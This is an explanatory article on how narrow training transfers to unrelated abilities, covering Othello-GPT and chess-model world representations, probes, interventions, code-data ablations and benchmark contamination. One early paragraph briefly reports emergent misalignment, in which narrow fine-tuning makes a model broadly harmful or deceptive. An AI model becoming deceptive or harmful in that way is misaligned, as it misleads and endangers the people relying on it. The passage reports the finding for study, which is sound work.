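# Unexpected transfer from domain-specific training to unrelated capabilities

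## What it means for training to reach beyond its domain

A neural network's *domain* is the kind of data and tasks it is trained on, such as chess games, protein sequences, program code or web pages. *Transfer* is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another. Engineers often seek transfer because training on a task with many examples can improve performance on a task with few. Transfer can also be unplanned, and a network may acquire knowledge or behaviors well outside the task its developers set. Psychologists have long studied transfer in people. Schools once taught Latin and mathematics in the belief that both strengthened reasoning in general, but experiments from 1901 onwards suggested that practice carries over mainly between tasks that share elements.

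The subject includes very different kinds of results. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. It started from random weights and received neither a board nor the rules, yet after training its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) encoded which squares were empty, black or white. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, trained language models on a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), with and without its pure program code. For the same total amount of training, the model with code scored 14.38% lower on average on mathematics tests than the one without it.

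The Othello and mathematics results are different findings, although both could be described as a network learning more than its task. The Othello board is a *latent variable*, a quantity that never appears in the data but helps explain them. A network that represents the state and rules of whatever produces its data has a *world model*. Learning to represent the board and rules is still learning within the training domain. Othello-GPT's vocabulary has 60 entries, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, so it cannot be tested on anything else. The mathematics result concerns a score outside the training domain of code, and it does not show what changed inside the network.

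Another kind of finding concerns a model's general behaviour, meaning how honest, helpful or harmful its answers are across all subjects. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model broadly harmful or deceptive. A model's behaviour can change in this way without its test scores changing, and a model can track the state of a board perfectly without gaining any skill elsewhere, so evidence for one kind of finding is weak evidence for the others.

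The practical question is whether the effects of narrow training stay within its domain as models grow. A larger model might have room to keep a new skill apart from its old ones, or it might equally have more connections through which a small change can spread.

### Why prediction can teach more than prediction

Most of these networks learn by predicting missing data. In next-token prediction, the network reads a sequence from left to right and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts its weights so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. In masked prediction, which many protein models use, the training program hides some tokens and the network predicts them from the tokens on both sides. Neither method requires data labeled with the board position or the protein's shape.

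Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, call this intuition natural but not formal. They make it precise with a toy source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown moment gives each of the three positions a probability of one third. Zeros and ones are equally common overall, so their frequencies alone predict the next bit no better than chance.

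Tracking the position does much better, because the best forecast depends on it even though no token is labeled with it. Suppose the observer sees a 1. It is either the fixed 1, with probability 2/3, or a random bit that happened to be 1, with probability 1/3, since the first is twice as likely. A random bit follows the fixed 1, and a 0 always follows the random bit, so the probability that the next token is 0 is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3. If the next token is another 1 instead, it must be the random bit, and the token after it is certain to be 0.

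The observer's probabilities over the hidden positions form a *belief state*. After each new token x, the new belief in state j is proportional to the sum, over all earlier states i, of the old belief in i times the probability that the source emits x and moves from i to j. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) states that, in general, optimal prediction for such a source reduces to inferring this distribution and knowing what each hidden state tends to emit. The belief state also contains information that the next-token probabilities don't. After both "01" and "10", 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, but the observer knows the position exactly only after "01", which matters for predicting every later token. Shai and colleagues could read belief states from the activations of small transformers (the standard design for language models), including distinctions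 that don't affect the next-token probabilities.

None of this guarantees that a real network will build such a representation. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for some sources, the final internal state a next-token predictor uses to produce its output can fail to be a belief state. Consistent with this, Shai and colleagues found that for one source the belief state was spread over several layers and missing from the last. Training on prediction rewards inferring the hidden cause only as far as that improves the forecast, and it equally rewards a shortcut that forecasts the training data just as well.

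### Narrow from the start, or narrow afterwards

Othello-GPT was trained from scratch on Othello moves, so any structure in its activations came from those moves and perhaps partly from the network's design. It also had no earlier skills for the training to damage. Training from scratch on narrow data is therefore a clean way to study latent variables.

Most language models in use first go through *pretraining*, a long run on a large and varied corpus, and then *fine-tuning*, shorter training on a chosen task. Narrow fine-tuning therefore acts on a model that has already learned a great deal. If the model's arithmetic improves after fine-tuning on puzzles, it may have learned something new from them, or it may be making better use of arithmetic it learned in pretraining. If its arithmetic gets worse, the new training may have overwritten the old skill, an effect researchers call *forgetting*.

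Results from one situation do not necessarily apply to the other. Othello-GPT does not show how training on Othello would change a chatbot. When a chatbot changes broadly after training on a narrow dataset, that does not show that the dataset alone was enough to produce the change. The code experiment fits neither situation, because it compared two broad models and code was part of a broad training mixture from the start.

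### Positive, null and negative transfer

Transfer is *positive* if the other training helps, *null* if nothing changes and *negative* if it harms. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned this into a measurable quantity. Take a training procedure A, data S from the source domain and data T from the target domain, and let R be the expected error on the target. The negative transfer gap is

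R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T)),

where ∅ means that the procedure receives no source data. A gap above zero means negative transfer, and a gap below zero means that the source data helped. The procedure must be the same on both sides, or a difference between two algorithms will pass for an effect of the data. In practice a null result means a gap too small to tell apart from the ordinary variation between training runs, so a single run on each side can rarely establish one.

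Whether training on the source domain helps or hurts also depends on how much target data there is. With no target data, the baseline is close to guessing and the source can hardly make it worse, but with plenty, even a slightly different source may do harm. By this reasoning, training on code could improve mathematics in a model that has seen little of it and worsen it in a model that has seen a lot. Such harm is well known, and *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) reviewed about fifty methods for overcoming it.

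*Spillover* is the narrower case of transfer to a domain with no examples in the specialised training. The code experiment does not count as spillover, because both versions of the corpus contained mathematics.

### Ablations, and what fills the gap

A *fixed-budget ablation* replaces one kind of training data with other data, keeping the total amount the same. If code were removed and not replaced, the model would also train on less data. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) points out this flaw in earlier studies of code. However, the replacement data also affects the model.

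An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose a model is trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 70 billion are web text, 20 billion are code and 10 billion are mathematics, and it scores 50 on a mathematics test. Suppose also that every 10 billion tokens of web text add 1 point to that score, every 10 billion of code add 2, and every 10 billion of mathematics add 5. Now suppose the code is removed from the corpus.

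| What replaces the 20 billion tokens of code | Score without code | Apparent effect of code |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (80 billion tokens remain) | 46 | +4 |
| Web text | 48 | +2 |
| Web text and mathematics, in their existing proportions | 49 | +1 |
| Mathematics | 56 | −6 |

Code adds 4 points in every row, but the ablation measures that gain minus the gain from whatever replaces the code. If the replacement adds more than 4 points, code appears harmful even though it helps. Zhao and colleagues enlarged all the remaining kinds of data in proportion, so their model without code also trained on more mathematics, which may account for part of the 14.38%. They therefore describe their result as an effect of substitution. They also kept text that mixes code with explanation in both versions, so the figure applies only to standalone programs.

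Petty and colleagues ran the comparison in two ways. In their "competitive" design, code replaces some of the ordinary language while the total stays at 132 billion tokens. Their "additive" design keeps all 132 billion tokens of language, adds code on top, and compares the results with language-only models trained on the same total number of tokens. More code went with better arithmetic in both designs, but the benefit peaked only in the competitive one, at 40–50% code.

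### Probes, and who does the work

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity, such as the state of one Othello square, from a network's activations. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations carry that information in some form. But the moves determine the board, so the activations might contain only a record of the moves, from which a sufficiently flexible probe could compute the board.

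In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed also testing the same probe on a control task that only the probe itself could have learned. They call a probe selective if it scores high on the real task and low on the control. Belinkov (2021) reports in *Probing Classifiers* that linear probes tend to be more selective than nonlinear ones. As another check, Li and colleagues also ran their probes on an untrained copy of the network.

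A probe can also score well on something that is obvious from the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) calculated that one can predict 80% of the squares on an Othello board from who placed each disc, ignoring the captures that flip discs to the other colour. Chance is 46%. A linear probe that classifies Othello-GPT's squares as black, white or empty gets 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks anything beyond disc placement. A linear probe that classifies each disc as "mine" or "theirs" gets 99%, compared with 81% from disc placement, which is evidence that the network keeps track of the flips.

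### Interventions, and their side effects

A network may contain information that it never uses. Researchers test for this with an *intervention*, in which they edit the activations and observe the output. In the Othello case, they change the activations until the probe classifies one square as a different colour, then check whether the network's predicted moves are legal on the altered board.

The edit risks putting the network into a state that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric illustration in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If normal activations fill a circle of radius 1, an edit that takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, although both original points were normal. Such states are often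 harmless. In the cases that Grant and colleagues call pernicious, the abnormal state switches on a pathway that plays no part in normal operation but happens to produce the answer the experimenter expected.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily this happens by planting such pathways in language models. When an optimiser searched for successful edits on a task about gendered pronouns, 81–100% of its successes ran mainly through the planted pathways that were easiest to detect. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models (older, openly available language models), they found almost no sign of the problem. In the newer Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task looked suspect, but only when they barred the search from using the model's genuine signal. Ordinary edits therefore seem fairly safe, but optimised edits, which include the Othello ones, deserve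 more suspicion.

### Benchmarks, and questions the model has met before

The simplest way to look for transfer is to compare scores on a standard test, or *benchmark*, before and after training. This comparison is unreliable when the test questions were already in the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in the MATH-500 benchmark, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, both rates were zero. The Qwen model's MATH-500 score also rose after training that rewarded its answers at random. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so they cannot have taught it any, and they brought no reliable gain on newly generated arithmetic problems.

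Test questions that appear in training data in reworded form are harder to filter out than exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces, another programming benchmark. No standard filter that they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. Training on such items also raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark, by 10–11 percentage points on one reasoning test when the duplicates were as rare as in real corpora, but scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat. A gain on a single benchmark can therefore occur without any transfer to the wider skill.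 A claim of spillover needs gains on several related tests, preferably ones written after the training data were collected.

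## Othello-GPT: a move predictor that tracks the board

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8×8 board, taking turns to place discs of their own colour on empty squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player without a legal move passes. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on game records that list only the squares where players placed discs, not the flips or passes.

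The list of moves doesn't directly show the board because discs can change color after they are played. In the notation of these experiments, letters mark rows and numbers mark columns. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Suppose Black opens at C5. The white disc on D5 is now between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White replies at C6, which traps the disc on D5 diagonally between C6 and E4 and turns it white again.

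After the moves C5 and C6, the disc on D5 has changed colour twice, but D5 never appears in a game record because the four centre squares are full from the start. Its colour determines whether Black can play D6 next. D6 is legal because it traps the white disc on D5 against the black one on D4, but it would be illegal if D5 had stayed black. It is easy to work out which squares are occupied, since discs never leave the board, but working out their colours requires using the order and geometry of the moves.

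### Training on moves alone

Othello-GPT has eight layers and about 25 million parameters (adjustable weights). Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 human championship games. On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random play, 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained copy. To test for memorisation, they removed every game that opens at C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained again. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

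They then trained probes on the activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate each kind of probe reached in any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (two layers) | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did little better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, while the nonlinear probes recovered almost the whole board from the trained networks. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), notes the concern that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself. The untrained network is partial evidence against this, because its activations also carry information about the moves, yet the nonlinear probe recovered hardly more from them than the linear one did. So the trained network must have learned to do much of the computation,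 although the probe could have done the last part.

The intervention experiment tested whether the network uses this information. Li and colleagues held the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations x by gradient descent, repeating the step

x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p(x) is the probe's reading of the board, B′ is the same board with one disc flipped, L measures the mismatch between them and α is the step size. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original board. They then took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves on B′, and counted wrongly included and wrongly omitted moves. Without the edit there were 2.68 such errors per case on average, and with it there were 0.12.

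In another 1,000 cases, B′ was a board that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is stronger evidence because a network that had only stored associations between move sequences and next moves would have had no sequence to draw on for those boards.

### Why "mine" and "yours" work better than black and white

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) changed only the labels, classifying each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes on the same network then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% with the labels "black", "white" and "empty".

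Simple arithmetic explains the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes. Let s be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opposing disc. A disc is black exactly when m × s = +1. A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum, am + bs + c. To detect black discs, this sum would have to be positive when m and s have the same sign and negative when they differ. The two same-sign cases give a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. The two opposite-sign cases also add up to 2c, but the first total would have to be positive and the second negative, so no weights work. A nonlinear probe can compute the product m × s, so it can detect black discs.

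The relative coding also suits the task. For either player, a legal move requires a line of the opponent's discs with one of the player's own at the far end. A network that stored discs as black and white would need every such rule twice, or an extra step to convert the colours. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found matching structure in the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier moves to later ones. Many heads attend only to every second move, and so only to the moves of a single player. The original linear probes therefore failed as much because of the researchers' choice of labels as because of the network, and a failed probe elsewhere may have the same cause.

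Labelling discs "mine" or "yours" makes the model's internal board much simpler to edit. Instead of running gradient descent, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for one of these labels to the activations. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. An optimiser can find edits that work through abnormal pathways. Adding one fixed direction is much less likely to do this, so the result supports the original finding better than repeating the original method would have.

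They also found a linear direction for whether the latest move had flipped a given disc. Subtracting that direction cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board as it would be if the disc had not flipped.

Probes can sometimes read the board from a network that does not use it to choose moves. Hazineh and colleagues trained smaller networks and found that one with a single layer and a single attention head picks legal moves about 95% of the time. Linear probes could read much of the board from one-layer networks, but editing the board representation changed the predicted moves as expected only in a deeper network with four layers. Even in the eight-layer network, edits to the last two layers had no effect, although probe accuracy there was close to its peak.

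### How much of the board requires flips

Garg could predict 80% of squares from disc placement, which is the strictest of three baselines. Each baseline is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a summary of the moves and computes no flips. Garg calls such a baseline a *floor*, the score a probe has to beat before its accuracy is evidence of anything more.

- With only the square's position and the move number, a classifier is right 62% of the time.
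- Adding whether either player used the square in the last four moves, and how far it lies from the latest move, raises this to 66%.
- Adding whether anyone ever played the square, who did and how long ago raises it to about 80%.

Empty squares, which are easy to identify from the list of moves, account for much of the 80%. On occupied squares alone, the classifier with the richest summary is right only 64% of the time.

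The *ceiling* is exactly 100%, because the moves fully determine the board. The gap between floor and ceiling is the *headroom*, here 38, 34 and 20 percentage points. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

For example, if the richest summary has 80% accuracy, a probe with 89% accuracy closes (0.89 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 45% of the gap between that summary and perfect accuracy. Garg got the following results by running new probes on the original network, using 1,000 fresh games of random legal moves.

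| Labels and probe | Accuracy | Share above the 62% floor | Share above the 66% floor | Share above the 80% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | 74% | 33% | 24% | −30% |
| Black/white/empty, nonlinear | 89% | 72% | 68% | 45% |
| Mine/theirs/empty, linear | 99% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Mine/theirs/empty, nonlinear | 98% | 96% | 95% | 92% |

When discs are labeled black or white, disc placement accounts for all of the linear probe's accuracy and much of the nonlinear probe's. When they are labeled mine or theirs, the linear probe recovers nearly all the information that flips add to placement. Garg concludes that the case for a world model is strongest with the mine/theirs labels.

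The 45% probably understates how well the network tracks the board. Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and therefore treats the shares as lower bounds. The best nonlinear probe of Li and colleagues was 98.3% accurate, which would be about 91% of the headroom if the 80% floor also holds for their test positions. The result for the linear black-and-white probe is more certain, because even the best one in the original work was 79.6% accurate, no better than disc placement.

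The recovered headroom shows that the activations reflect flips, but not how the network computes them. A summary that approximated flips with rough rules would raise the floor, so less could be credited to the model.

### One board or many local rules

A conventional program would keep a board in memory and update it after every move, up to 60 times. Othello-GPT has only eight layers and can't chain that many updates, so it must reach the final board by some shortcut, which may be a set of rough rules.

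Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that the shortcut is a large collection of independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron in an early layer implements roughly this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule is often right, but A4 may have been legal because of a different line. In that case the discs below it did not flip, and other neurons have to correct the mistake. If they are right, the network has no general concept of flipping, only many special cases that together give a good estimate of the board.

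Singh, Wen and colleagues (*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, 2025) looked for such rules systematically. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict how strongly the neuron fires. In layer 5, trees only four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variation in firing for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced such neurons with the fitted trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they deleted the neurons.

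They also switched off only the neurons for one pattern that makes a square legal, such as a particular diagonal. For squares outside the central 4×4 area, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of those where a different pattern made the square legal. This difference indicates that the trees describe what the neurons do. But in most cases the move kept much of its probability, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues mention one candidate from earlier work: circuits that pass changes of ownership from move to move and do not follow simple rules.

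These findings are weaker evidence against a world model than they may seem. The neurons in layers 5 and 6 mostly detect legal moves, and a move in Othello is legal if it fits a local pattern of an empty square, a run of opposing discs, and then one of your own. Counting every playable square, direction and length of run gives 960 such patterns, fewer than the neurons in one layer. A player that never makes an illegal move could be built this way, and one reader replied to Lin and colleagues that their bag of rules might be close to the best solution this architecture allows. Rules that take the state of the board as input also require the network to represent that state. The rival reading is more of a challenge to the earlier step, in which the network works out the colours of the discs.

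The network's representations of different squares share structure. Standard linear probes use 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaces them with a probe that has one vector r for each square, one vector f for each state, and a matrix B computed from the activations. The score for square i being in state j is rᵢᵀBfⱼ, so all squares share the same three state vectors. This probe has about 57,000 parameters instead of 98,000 and still reaches 99%. Edits based on it bring the errors close to zero, even when they change several squares at once. The shared vectors should not have been enough if the network stored each square in its own unrelated way.

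The single-board account is weakest in the late game. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the network often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full board, and its representation of the board becomes less accurate. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so cruder rules may be enough. Yet editing the board representation in these positions still cut the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, which suggests that the network uses both the board and cruder rules. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves rises through the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Its first choice is almost always legal, but a network that followed the rules exactly would give illegal moves no probability at any stage.

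The training games also matter. Cao and colleagues report that the model trained on championship games, unlike the one trained on random play, fails a stricter test of coherence by Vafa and colleagues, because it can accept a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that leads to the same board. Random games cover far more of the possible positions, but there were also over a hundred times as many of them, so it is unclear whether variety or quantity made the difference.

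On balance, the network seems to compute the board state using a mix of partial methods and to store the result in one consistent format that later layers use. "World model" is a fair name for that format, as long as the term doesn't imply a clean simulation of the game.

### Several rule sets, and several networks

If the network's knowledge were tied to one game's move patterns, training on two games should produce two separate mechanisms. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks the size of the original Othello-GPT on pairs of games. One variant flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Another deletes trapped discs and has different rules for legal moves. A third, called Iago, is ordinary Othello with the square names scrambled.

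The networks largely shared one board between the two games. A probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other nearly as well as that game's own probe. For Iago, however, the network had evidently built the same board twice, in two orientations. The two sets of probe directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 means identical directions). Rotating one set raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment.

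Where the rules conflict, a small circuit in layers 4 and 5 determines which set the model applies. Many openings are legal in both ordinary Othello and the variant with fewer flips, but lead to different boards. For such openings, Chawla and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to next moves that are legal in only one of the two games. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of that probability, and steering the circuit could raise their share to 68% or lower it to 1%. The study tested only equal mixtures of two games in one architecture, with one training run each.

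Training on a variant played on the same board did not improve the network's predictions in ordinary Othello. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the network trained only on ordinary Othello scored 0.995 on that game. Networks trained on the same number of ordinary games plus as many games of a variant scored 0.991 or 0.992. There was almost no room for improvement, so the comparison can't show whether a variant would have helped a network trained on fewer ordinary games.

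Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, each model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%.

They also compared the models' activations after aligning them with a linear map, and found similarities of up to 97.2%. They regard this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, but that seems too generous. Two networks that read the same moves can end up with similar activations without either representing the board correctly. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and the two with the highest similarity, BART and Mistral, still predicted illegal moves about a third of the time on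 random games.

Pretraining on language raised the error rate of six of the seven models when they had only 2,000 random games to learn from. GPT-2's error rate rose from 49.2% to 74.4%, while Mistral's fell from 48.2% to 33.8%. With the full set of random games, language pretraining made no measurable difference.

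## Chess transcripts: tracking the board and breaking the rules

The version of Othello-GPT trained on human games had only about 140,000 of them, but many more human chess games are available. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million.

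The networks read each game one character at a time, as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict the next character. This notation gives a piece's type and destination but usually not its starting square, so a player must know where the pieces are to make a legal move. Like Othello-GPT, the networks started from random weights and were trained only on moves. After training, 99.6% of the smaller network's moves and 99.8% of the larger one's were legal. In a random sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the networks were not repeating memorized games.

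### Reading the board and deleting a piece

Karvonen trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as holding one of six types of piece, labelled "mine" or "yours". The probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller, compared with about 75% in untrained copies. The untrained figure is high partly because empty squares are common and easy to guess. For individual types of piece, the probes' F1 score (which penalises both missed pieces and false detections) was above 0.97 in the trained networks and below 0.69 in the untrained ones.

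To test whether the networks use this board, Karvonen took 5,000 positions and, in each one, found a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2. Subtracting the probe's direction for "my pawn on C2" from the activations at several layers deleted the pawn from the internal board, while the text of the game stayed the same. Karvonen then sampled five moves from the edited network and checked whether they were legal on the original board and on the edited one.

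| Network | Legal on the original board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, unedited | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, unedited | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

The unedited networks score about 41% on the altered board because they often move the piece that is no longer there. An edit could raise this score just by discouraging moves with that piece, without otherwise changing the internal board. The scores on the original board suggest that it does more. After the edit, 14.6% of the 16-layer network's moves were illegal on the original board, but only 8.0% were illegal on the altered one. So at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only because the piece was gone, such as a queen moving to C2. But the edit also made other pawns less distinct on the internal board.

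### Soundness, and an opponent that looks for mistakes

A legal-move rate of 99.8% is an average over ordinary positions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) sets a stricter standard. It calls a model *sound* if the model chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that can be continued. Checking every possible chess game is infeasible, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a model is unsound.

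Balogh and Jelasity use an opponent program to search for counterexamples. After ten moves from a training game, the program plays White and the model plays Black. The program makes only legal moves, and it succeeds if the model replies illegally or wrongly declares the game over. The strongest version looks one move ahead. It calculates how much probability the model would give to illegal replies after each possible legal move by White, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. The model always plays its most probable move, so it fails as soon as an illegal reply is more probable than every legal one.

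They trained 24 models of 86 million parameters each on six collections of games. Some learned by next-token prediction, while others learned to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves, which removes any preference for good moves. In the table, the first three columns of results are for next-token models, and the last is for models trained on all legal moves.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Failures against random legal play | Failures against look-ahead | Failures against look-ahead (all-legal-moves training) |
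|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67.3% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 82.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 million by the chess engine Stockfish | 99.8% | 14.9% | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| 16 million human, from Lichess | 99.9% | 10.7% | 48.1% | 95.1% |

None of the models is sound. The model trained on 10 million random games plays legally 99.9% of the time in ordinary games, but the look-ahead opponent defeats it almost every time. Another 24 models with the more modern LLaMA design are even less sound.

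The next-token models trained on large collections of skilled games were much more robust. They learn which moves are good as well as which are legal, so they put most of their probability on a few moves and steer the game towards familiar positions. They probably also win sooner, which leaves fewer chances for mistakes. Against random play, games with the Lichess model lasted about 50 moves after the opening (counting each player's turn as one move), compared with 107 for the model trained on 10 million random games.

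Unfamiliar openings remove much of this advantage. A simpler look-ahead opponent, which considers only the most likely illegal reply, beat the Lichess model in just under 39% of games that began with familiar openings. Its win rate rose to 67% after 20 random opening moves and 86% after 60.

Game length explains much of why models trained on all legal moves appear less sound in the last column. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many of these models played legally until about that point and then began making illegal moves. These failures count because a sound model would keep playing legally, but they are a different fault from not knowing how the pieces move.

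An illegal move does not always mean that the model has tracked the board incorrectly. The most common errors included moving a blocked piece, failing to respond to a check, and breaking movement rules, such as by jumping over pieces. A model could make these mistakes if it tracked the board accurately but had a poor grasp of the rules. Only an attempt to move from an empty square or to move an opponent's piece clearly indicates that it has lost track of the board.

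### Does the board in the probe affect the moves?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board that a probe decodes has no causal role in choosing moves. They built an opponent that plays whichever legal move makes the probe most inaccurate. If the model used the decoded board to choose its moves, errors in that board should lead to many illegal moves. The opponent made the probe much less accurate, but it defeated the model trained on 10 million random games only 54% of the time, less often than random play did. About 81% of the illegal moves that the Lichess model made against this opponent were also illegal on the decoded board.

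They also trained some models and probes together, which made the probes almost perfect on the larger collections but barely reduced illegal moves. Finally, they compared the gradients for the board reading and the next-move prediction, which are the directions in which the activations would have to change to improve each one. These directions were almost at right angles, as they would be if the two outputs relied on separate information.

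This seems to contradict Karvonen's result, even though both studies used Lichess games. The most likely explanation is that Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, whereas Karvonen edited middle layers. When Karvonen edited one layer at a time in the 8-layer network, up to 85.5% of moves were legal on the altered board after an edit to a middle layer, but only 42.5% were after an edit to the last layer, almost the same as the 41% without any edit. Testing only the last layer would therefore suggest that Karvonen's network doesn't use its board representation either. By that layer the move is largely determined, and there is no later layer for the board to influence.

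The tests also differ in that Karvonen changed the model's internal board, while the probe-attacking opponent changed the game itself. That opponent can fool a probe on the last layer while the board in a middle layer stays correct. Balogh and Jelasity also labelled pieces as white or black, which made Othello boards much harder for linear probes to read. Their separately trained probes were right on only 88–92% of occupied squares in the next-token models trained on the three largest collections.

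The joint training result is harder to dismiss, because a network that can output a nearly perfect board must compute it somewhere, yet these networks still played illegal moves. Perhaps they computed the board too late to use it, or applied faulty rules to it. Editing the models' middle layers would help distinguish these explanations. For now, Karvonen's edits are the better evidence that a chess model can use the board it computes, but the adversarial games show that this does not make its play reliable.

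### What a model extrapolates

Another way to look for a world model is to teach a network something new and see how it generalises. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) call their method an *inductive bias probe* in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when its examples allow many. Despite the name, the method does not read activations.

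In Othello, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled games, and recorded its predictions for other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. The labels are arbitrary, so a new board has no correct answer. But a model that generalises from the board should treat two games that reach the same board alike, and its answers for different boards should be unrelated. This gives two scores:

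R = P(same prediction | same board)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

R and D are both rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer whose top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by these measures learning to play Othello had not made the network generalise from the board. Training did raise R in the other four architectures tested, which process moves recurrently.

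The models tend to group boards by their legal next moves, which is the distinction that next-move prediction rewards. For pairs of different boards that allow the same next moves, the transformer's D was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for pairs that allow different ones. All five architectures showed such a gap. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same moves as the true board.

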